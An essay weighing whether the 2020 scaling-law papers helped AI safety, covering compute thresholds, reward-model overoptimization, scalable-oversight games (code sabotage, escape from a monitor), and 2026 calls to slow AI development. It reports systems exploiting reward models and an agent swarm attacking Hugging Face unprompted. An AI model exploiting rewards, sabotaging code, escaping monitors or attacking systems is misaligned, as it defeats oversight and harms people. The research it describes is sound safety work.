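Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied safety tests to "effective compute", which counts a better training method as additional compute. Governments used compute thresholds in an executive order by President Biden, the European Union's AI Act, and a 2025 California law on the largest models.

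| Rule | Date | Compute trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | September 2023 | Every 4-fold rise in effective compute | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| US executive order | October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers report safety tests to the government |
| OpenAI's draft framework | December 2023 | Every 2-fold rise in effective compute | Tests for dangerous abilities |
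| Google DeepMind's framework | May 2024 | Every 6-fold rise in effective compute | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties |
| California's law | September 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers publish safety information |

The company rules depend most on scaling laws, because converting a better method into an equivalent amount of compute requires a curve that relates performance to compute. Anthropic's first policy gave loss on a test set as an example measure of performance. Under the 2020 law, four times the compute lowers the loss by about 7%. A new training method that lowers the loss by 7% with no extra compute would therefore count as a fourfold increase in compute, and the company would have to run its tests.

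Government compute thresholds rely on scaling laws much less than forecasts do. The preamble to the EU AI Act describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It says regulators should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement it with benchmarks. The threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut. The US order described the models of concern by what they might do, such as helping non-experts make weapons or evading human control. It set a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ operations until the Commerce Department could write a better definition, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It did not explain how the government chose either number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

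The European threshold is about 30 times GPT-3's training compute, and the American one about 300 times. Both were meant to cover the next generation of models without covering every start-up. Neither text relies on a particular scaling exponent. To justify using compute, lawmakers needed to know only that the biggest models tended to be the most capable, which GPT-3 and ChatGPT had made obvious by 2023. The 2020 papers probably made the choice more respectable among experts, but similar thresholds would very likely exist without them.

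Fixed thresholds also become less useful over time. Astral Codex Ten cites Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms make training about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train when the EU Act came into force would need only about 10²⁴ in October 2026, well below the threshold.

Reasoning models make the problem worse. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) infers that GPT-5 probably was not built on a much better pretrained model, which suggests that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pretraining than from reinforcement learning. The 2020 laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can therefore become much more capable with hardly any change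 in the loss that a company might use to measure effective compute.

Both the EU Act and the California law count the compute used in reinforcement learning. But a reasoning model also does better when its user lets it think longer, or runs many copies and keeps the best answer. That compute is used after training, so it does not count towards either threshold. Two models on opposite sides of 10²⁵ operations may differ less in practice than a single model does between thinking briefly and thinking at length.

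Company policies have therefore moved towards testing what models can do. Recent versions set thresholds for particular abilities, such as helping someone with basic training to make a biological weapon. Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026. According to its policy page, the new version is built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported that the company had also dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A written risk report can take account of reasoning, tools and thinking time, which a compute count leaves out, but outsiders can check a compute count more easily than a company's judgement of its own risks.

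### Scaling laws for safety methods

Some researchers have used the scaling-law approach to measure when safety methods fail. When developers train a system on human feedback, they score it with a reward model, which only approximates people's preferences. A system that optimises too hard for that score will begin to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. When they generated *n* answers and kept the one that the small model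 liked best, the true score followed

true score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

where *d* measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's behaviour. The true score rises, peaks when *d* is *α* / 2*β*, and then falls, even though the small model's score keeps climbing. For reinforcement learning, the best formula has log *d* in place of the second *d*.

The team chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, so this was a real forecast. They also found that *α* and *β* change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so one can predict how much optimisation a given reward model can withstand. Larger reward models and more data both helped. The main weakness is that another neural network, with perfectly consistent preferences, stood in for people in the experiment.

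Later work supports the general shape better than the exact equation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of one alternative, but another simple curve fitted about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data as a variable. They proved, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted amount of optimisation, whichever is smaller. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people, three smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula explained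 97% to 99% of the variation. If one ignores the constants, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the achievable gain by only about 9%. Collecting more human feedback is therefore an inefficient way to make this method safe under heavy optimisation.

Another line of work asks whether a weaker system can supervise a stronger one, which researchers call scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set language models against one another in four games. One player, the Guard, tries to catch or resist the other, called Houdini:

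- **Mafia**: villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them.
- **Debate**: a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- **Backdoor Code**: an inspector looks for sabotage in a computer program.
- **Wargames**: a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" rated each model's skill in each role, such as debater or judge, using Elo, the chess rating system in which a player 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. It then plotted these ratings against the model's general rating, which came from a website where people vote on models' answers. In debates, judges improved with general ability, while debaters' success hardly changed. In the game Backdoor Code, saboteurs gained more from general ability than inspectors did, mostly because smarter models more often wrote sabotage that worked at all.

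The team also calculated what happens when a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Even with the best number of steps, oversight across a gap of 400 points in general rating succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The games used models from 2025 or earlier, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. But the rates fall so far short of the aircraft and nuclear reactor safety standards the team cites that more realistic tests would have to give very different results to be reassuring.

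The third application is forecasting rare failures. A developer might test a few thousand requests before release, but users may send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even when the likelihood was tiny. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests in a regular way, so they fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The method assumes that users send the same kinds of requests as the testers. The developer must also know which harmful behaviour to look for, so it doesn't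 solve the problem of unexpected abilities.

None of these three applications needed the 2020 equations. Gao and colleagues related reward to optimisation, Engels and colleagues related one rating to another, and Jones and colleagues used the statistics of extreme values. They took from the earlier work the habit of measuring a simple curve over a wide range and testing it by extrapolation. Two of the papers also have direct links to that work, since Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI with GPT-3 models and Kaplan co-authored the paper on rare behaviours. The habit of extrapolation may be the least visible benefit of the 2020 papers for safety, and the hardest to value, because statisticians and engineers extrapolated curves long before them.

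### Forecasting from measured abilities

Many forecasters now extrapolate the abilities they care about instead of loss. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

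These trends track ability over time, so they don't require a law that predicts loss or an estimate of training compute. They also reflect gains from any source, such as better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer thinking. That makes them more useful for timelines than the 2020 laws, particularly now that much of the progress comes after pretraining.

But the forecasts are very sensitive to the doubling time. In 2025 Redwood Research extrapolated from a doubling time of 170 days and estimated that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. With the doubling time of 4.2 months that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026, the same calculation gives about three years. Redwood's writers also do more than extrapolate the trend. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its forecaster had expected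 progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, but came to expect it to be faster.

METR's tasks also became too easy for the strongest models, so by May 2026 it considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Loss curves are less prone to this problem, since there is always more text to predict. A trend over time assumes that developers will keep increasing compute and improving their methods at about the same pace. If spending slowed, or a government limited the size of training runs, forecasters would need to know how ability depends on compute, which a trend over time doesn't show.

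## Was the gain for safety worth the faster progress?

Without OpenAI's 2020 papers, safety researchers could probably have made most of the same forecasts within about a year. If faster progress cut the time available to make AI safe by a few months, having the forecasts sooner could plausibly make up for it, but hardly if it cut two years. A stronger defense of the work is that safety research is much more productive once there are powerful models to study, so reaching those models sooner may have been worth some lost time.

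### A small share of one effort and a large share of another

In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session on an online forum, a reader asked Paul Christiano, Amodei's former colleague on OpenAI's safety team, to imagine that a hundred years later his research had clearly harmed the long-term future. Christiano listed five ways this might have happened, in roughly descending order of plausibility, and the last was that his research had made dangerous AI arrive sooner.

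He reasoned that even if he tried full-time to speed up AI, he would be a small part of a very large effort, whereas he was already a much larger part of the effort to make it safe. Work that helps both would therefore speed up AI only a little but help safety a lot. A participant in a later online debate illustrated this by assuming that ten people work on making AI more capable for every one who works on safety, and that all are equally good. If every safety researcher changed sides, AI would progress at most 10% faster. If they instead stopped publishing, safety research might slow by half.

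One reader, probably Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, pointed out a weakness in the 2021 argument. If people who worry about AI are right, they understand important things that most other researchers get wrong, and a few people who know what to work on can achieve as much as a much larger group. In the example above, if each safety researcher accomplished as much as ten others, they could double the speed of AI progress by switching to capabilities work. The bet on scale was this kind of insight in 2019.

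The argument also suits some kinds of work better than others. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) used it to defend reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the 2017 method of training a system on people's comparisons of its behavior. RLHF began as a safety method and also made models more useful. Scaling laws were closer to the reverse, because they showed how to make models better and also gave safety researchers some forecasts. In the comments on his post, Christiano wrote that the big argument for harm was "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models", not RLHF.

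He had done some of that training himself. He guessed, "wildly" by his own account, that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI but not the top 10, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. But a hundred people who each brought it forward by three days would together bring it forward by about ten months, even though each person's part would be negligible.

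Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that people working on RLHF used to argue that it might well not happen without them. Anyone who argues this can't also excuse its side effects by saying that others would have done it. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to do it, and that the value lay in doing it early enough to start on the next problem. The same reasoning applies to scaling laws. If another group would have published the equations within a year, publishing them sped up AI by at most a year, but it also gave safety researchers their forecasts at most a year early.

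### Spending early to avoid a jump later

Christiano also thinks that much of the time lost to faster progress is regained later, because faster progress reduces the hardware overhang. Companies can raise their spending on training much faster than chips improve. If they are spending little when they discover that scale works, they can increase spending a hundredfold within a few years, and AI improves abruptly. If they are already spending a lot, they have less room to increase it. He would therefore much rather transformative AI arrive when training it costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion.

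In a separate online exchange, he guessed that if AI looks a year more advanced today, powerful AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because building chips, training researchers and raising investment also take time.

To illustrate with invented dates, suppose that without the 2020 work, people would have noticed the potential of large language models at the start of 2021 and built dangerous AI at the start of 2036. With it, they notice at the start of 2020 and build dangerous AI in the middle of 2035. Safety researchers lose a year in which hardly anyone would have been paying attention, but the period of warning grows from 15 years to 15 and a half.

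If a year of warning is worth twice as much as a year without it, gaining half a year of warning exactly makes up for losing a year without it. Christiano thinks later years are worth much more because more people work on safety and they have better systems to study. He guessed that most of the safety community's work so far was at least ten times less valuable than work done close to a catastrophe would be.

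On balance, he thought faster progress had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. He would have preferred GPT-3 to exist in 2010, because the world would have had more time to respond. The scaling paper came out four months before GPT-3, so by his reckoning it appeared almost exactly when faster progress turned from good to bad. He also said he might later conclude that faster progress in 2023 had been good after all, if the safety work done that year turned out to matter little.

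The overhang argument depends on chips becoming available at about the same rate whatever happens in AI. This is nearly true in the short run, since the chips for a very large language model existed before anyone trained one. It is false over several years, because the boom after ChatGPT led companies to buy far more chips. The 2020 work helped use up the spare chips that existed then, but it also helped create demand for many more.

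Another participant in the exchange argued that using up an overhang is clearly good only if someone else would almost certainly have used it anyway, and if using it early doesn't lead people to spend more or find new methods sooner. GPT-3 meets the first condition fairly well but fails the second, since it prompted researchers at several large companies to ask for more compute.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic, objects that a company racing carelessly could give the same justification. Altman used it for OpenAI. By Ellen's account, Altman then asked the United Arab Emirates to invest heavily in making new chips, which would add to the stock of chips he had said he wanted to use up. Ellen also reports that Tom Brown was in advanced talks about cheap access to a new kind of supercomputer shortly before he left for Anthropic.

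Using an argument selectively doesn't make it false. But anyone who sincerely feared an overhang would have had reason to oppose making more chips as well as to use the existing ones. Ellen's examples suggest that for some people the overhang was an additional reason to do what they already wanted.

### Influence from the front

Amodei's own defence, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that careful people can change an industry by leading it, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

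Some evidence suggests that rivals copy Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy within a year. In September 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But Amodei concedes the main drawback in the 2026 essay, writing that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

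In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic is running two races and leading others into both. Thezvi believes its safety practices are still far from good enough, which would make this a poor trade. Amodei admits that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

One reader of Ellen's criticism defended the strategy differently, arguing that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the companies will hire people who worry less, and progress will slow only a little. This argument is persuasive for an ordinary engineer at a large company, but less so for the OpenAI team, who were much harder to replace.

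Their influence within OpenAI was also limited. Ellen writes that OpenAI soon turned GPT-3 into a commercial product, contrary to Amodei's plan to hold the models back. The group's later influence came mostly through Anthropic, which added another competitor to the field.

Powerful models also give safety researchers something to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gives this as the reason slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and addressing their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

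If he is right, GPT-3 itself gave safety researchers very little to work with, and the 2020 work helped them only by making today's models arrive sooner. It also brought more dangerous models closer, so safety benefits only if the time between the first models worth studying and the first catastrophic ones has become longer. The benefit of having models to study therefore depends on whether the overhang argument is right.

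### Would secrecy have kept the benefit?

Several of the forecasting gains could have happened even if the OpenAI team had not published the scaling laws. OpenAI could have predicted GPT-4's loss with private equations, and Cotra had read a draft of the paper before she released her timeline forecast. Sending the results to a few dozen trusted researchers would probably have given safety work most of the same foresight.

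If the result had stayed private, outsiders could not have checked it or been persuaded by it, and DeepMind could not have corrected OpenAI's rule for allocating compute. That correction improved forecasts, but it also helped every developer train better models.

Ellen argues that publishing the scaling laws drew competitors' attention to scale, and that anyone who wanted gradual progress had no reason to publish them. He compares the research to finding out how to speed up fission reactions, which is also scientifically interesting. But GPT-3 and ChatGPT seem to have attracted more competitors than the equations did, and withholding only the equations would probably have delayed others by no more than six months.

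In 2026 henryaj compared the scaling researchers unfavourably with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb possible. Szilard kept the idea from most other scientists, filed a patent the following year, and urged colleagues not to spread it. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he believed that Germany was working on one. In henryaj's view, safety-minded AI researchers skipped the secrecy and went straight to building, although nobody else was obviously spending millions on language models.

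But Szilard's secrecy didn't work for long. In early 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris to withhold its measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. The group published them in *Nature* that April, and other physicists then had little reason to hold back. Secrecy works only if every group close to the result agrees to it. For scaling laws, those groups included at least Baidu, MIT and Google.

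The comparison works better as a criticism of how little the researchers seem to have tried. There is hardly any public evidence that they considered a delay or asked Google and Facebook to agree to one. Six months of secrecy might have been worth little, but they could easily have found out whether anyone else was willing to delay.

### A break-even sum

A simple sum shows what the two sides would have to believe. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Let

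- *A* be the number of months by which the work sped up AI,
- *r* be the share of those months that a smaller overhang wins back later,
- *s* be the share of safety progress that depends on calendar time, because people need time to think, train students and pass laws,
- *P* be the months of safety progress gained from foresight.

Powerful AI then arrives *A* × (1 − *r*) months sooner, and the safety progress lost is *s* times that. The work pays if

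*P* > *s* × *A* × (1 − *r*)

If *P* = 4, *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5, the break-even point is a speedup of 4 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 16 months. If the work sped up AI by 3 months, the loss is 0.75 months of safety progress, well below the gain of 4 months. If it sped up AI by 24 months, the loss is 6 months, which exceeds the gain.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

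| Inputs | Acceleration at which the work breaks even |
|---|---|
| *P* = 4, *s* = 0.5, *r* = 0.5 | 16 months |
| Little gained from foresight: *P* = 1 | 4 months |
| Safety depends heavily on time: *s* = 0.9 | 9 months |
| Safety depends little on time: *s* = 0.2 | 40 months |
| No time won back: *r* = 0 | 8 months |
| Most time won back: *r* = 0.8 | 40 months |

With the first row's inputs, the break-even point falls within the estimated delay for the bet on scale, six months to two years, so the result depends on *A*. With *P* = 1, the work fails to break even anywhere in that range unless both *s* and *r* take their most favourable values in the table, which moves the break-even point to 25 months.

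The foresight gain, *P*, therefore needs evidence more than any other input, and a gain of four months is hard to justify. If the equations came 12 months earlier than they otherwise would have, safety research would have had to go a third faster for that whole year to gain four months. If they came six months early and made the research 10% faster, *P* would be only 0.6 months.

Christiano's experience suggests that the gain for safety was small. He had expected safety methods in which AI systems help people judge difficult questions to start working well with models the size of Curie, one of GPT-3's smaller versions. He later said he had been off by a factor of about 100. He knew the scaling laws as well as almost anyone outside the team, but he could not predict from them when these methods would work.

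The equations can also be judged separately from the decision to train GPT-3. If they came *T* months early, they can't have sped up AI by much more than *T* months, and safety researchers had their extra foresight for the same *T* months, so the length of the head start cancels out. With *s* and *r* at 0.5, if AI also came *T* months sooner, the equations were worth it only if they made safety research more than 25% faster during those months. If AI came sooner by only a fifth of *T*, the threshold is 5%. Most companies did not act on the equations until they saw a successful product, so the lower threshold is probably closer to the truth, and the equations alone may have helped safety about as much as they hurt it. That is not true of GPT-3, which sped up AI much more without improving forecasts.

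### What the sum leaves out

The sum treats all months as equal, but Christiano values late months more. If a late month is worth *k* early ones, the loss becomes *s* × *A* × (1 − *k* × *r*). With *k* = 2 and *r* = 0.5, the loss is zero, so any gain in foresight makes the work worthwhile, however much it sped up AI. With *k* = 10, any *r* above 0.1 makes the loss negative, so someone who accepts Christiano's view of late months could judge the work worthwhile without any gain in foresight. But *r* could be negative if excitement over GPT-3 led companies to build chips they would not otherwise have built. A higher *k* would then make the loss larger.

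Competition may also make the late months less useful. A year is worth more to safety when two companies cautiously study powerful models than when six hurry to release them. In the discussion of RLHF, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, while Christiano estimated one to four. But Habryka worried more about the larger number of companies in the race than about the lost weeks.

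The sum also leaves out the benefits of AI arriving sooner, which were Amodei's first reason for working on it. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, having it a month sooner would save about 500,000 lives. That is one in 16,000 of the eight billion people alive, so if losing a month of preparation raised the chance of AI killing everyone by more than one in 16,000, the expected deaths would outnumber the lives saved. People who think the risk is negligible will conclude that the 2020 work was good even if it did nothing for safety.

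### The scaling researchers' calls to slow down

By 2026 Amodei was asking for more time. In June Anthropic backed a pause in development, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier ..." agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company would not stop alone because it thought this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

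In September Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up progress drastically as it got better at helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make the models safer.

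The year or two he wants is about how much sooner the bet on scale came because of his group, going by the upper part of the range. He could reply that time is more valuable now than it was in 2020 because the models are now worth studying, and Christiano's reasoning supports him. But this defence works only if the industry actually slows down now, because otherwise the early months were lost without gaining the more valuable later ones.

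The first replies were mixed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind supported the proposal, while President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

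On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called this delay "very substantial", and more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he pointed out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, six weeks of work achieves what took three months in 2025. The pause is also only partial, because smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of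 the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

The second essay also proposed laws to slow the whole industry. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes one possible rule, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman suggested flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Representative Greg Casar said slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

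Amodei has commercial reasons to present himself as the careful one, and Anthropic had raised about $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before the second essay. But he asks for rules that would bind his own company. He does not say scaling up language models was a mistake. He writes that Anthropic has made many mistakes but its record supports its overall strategy. He still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.
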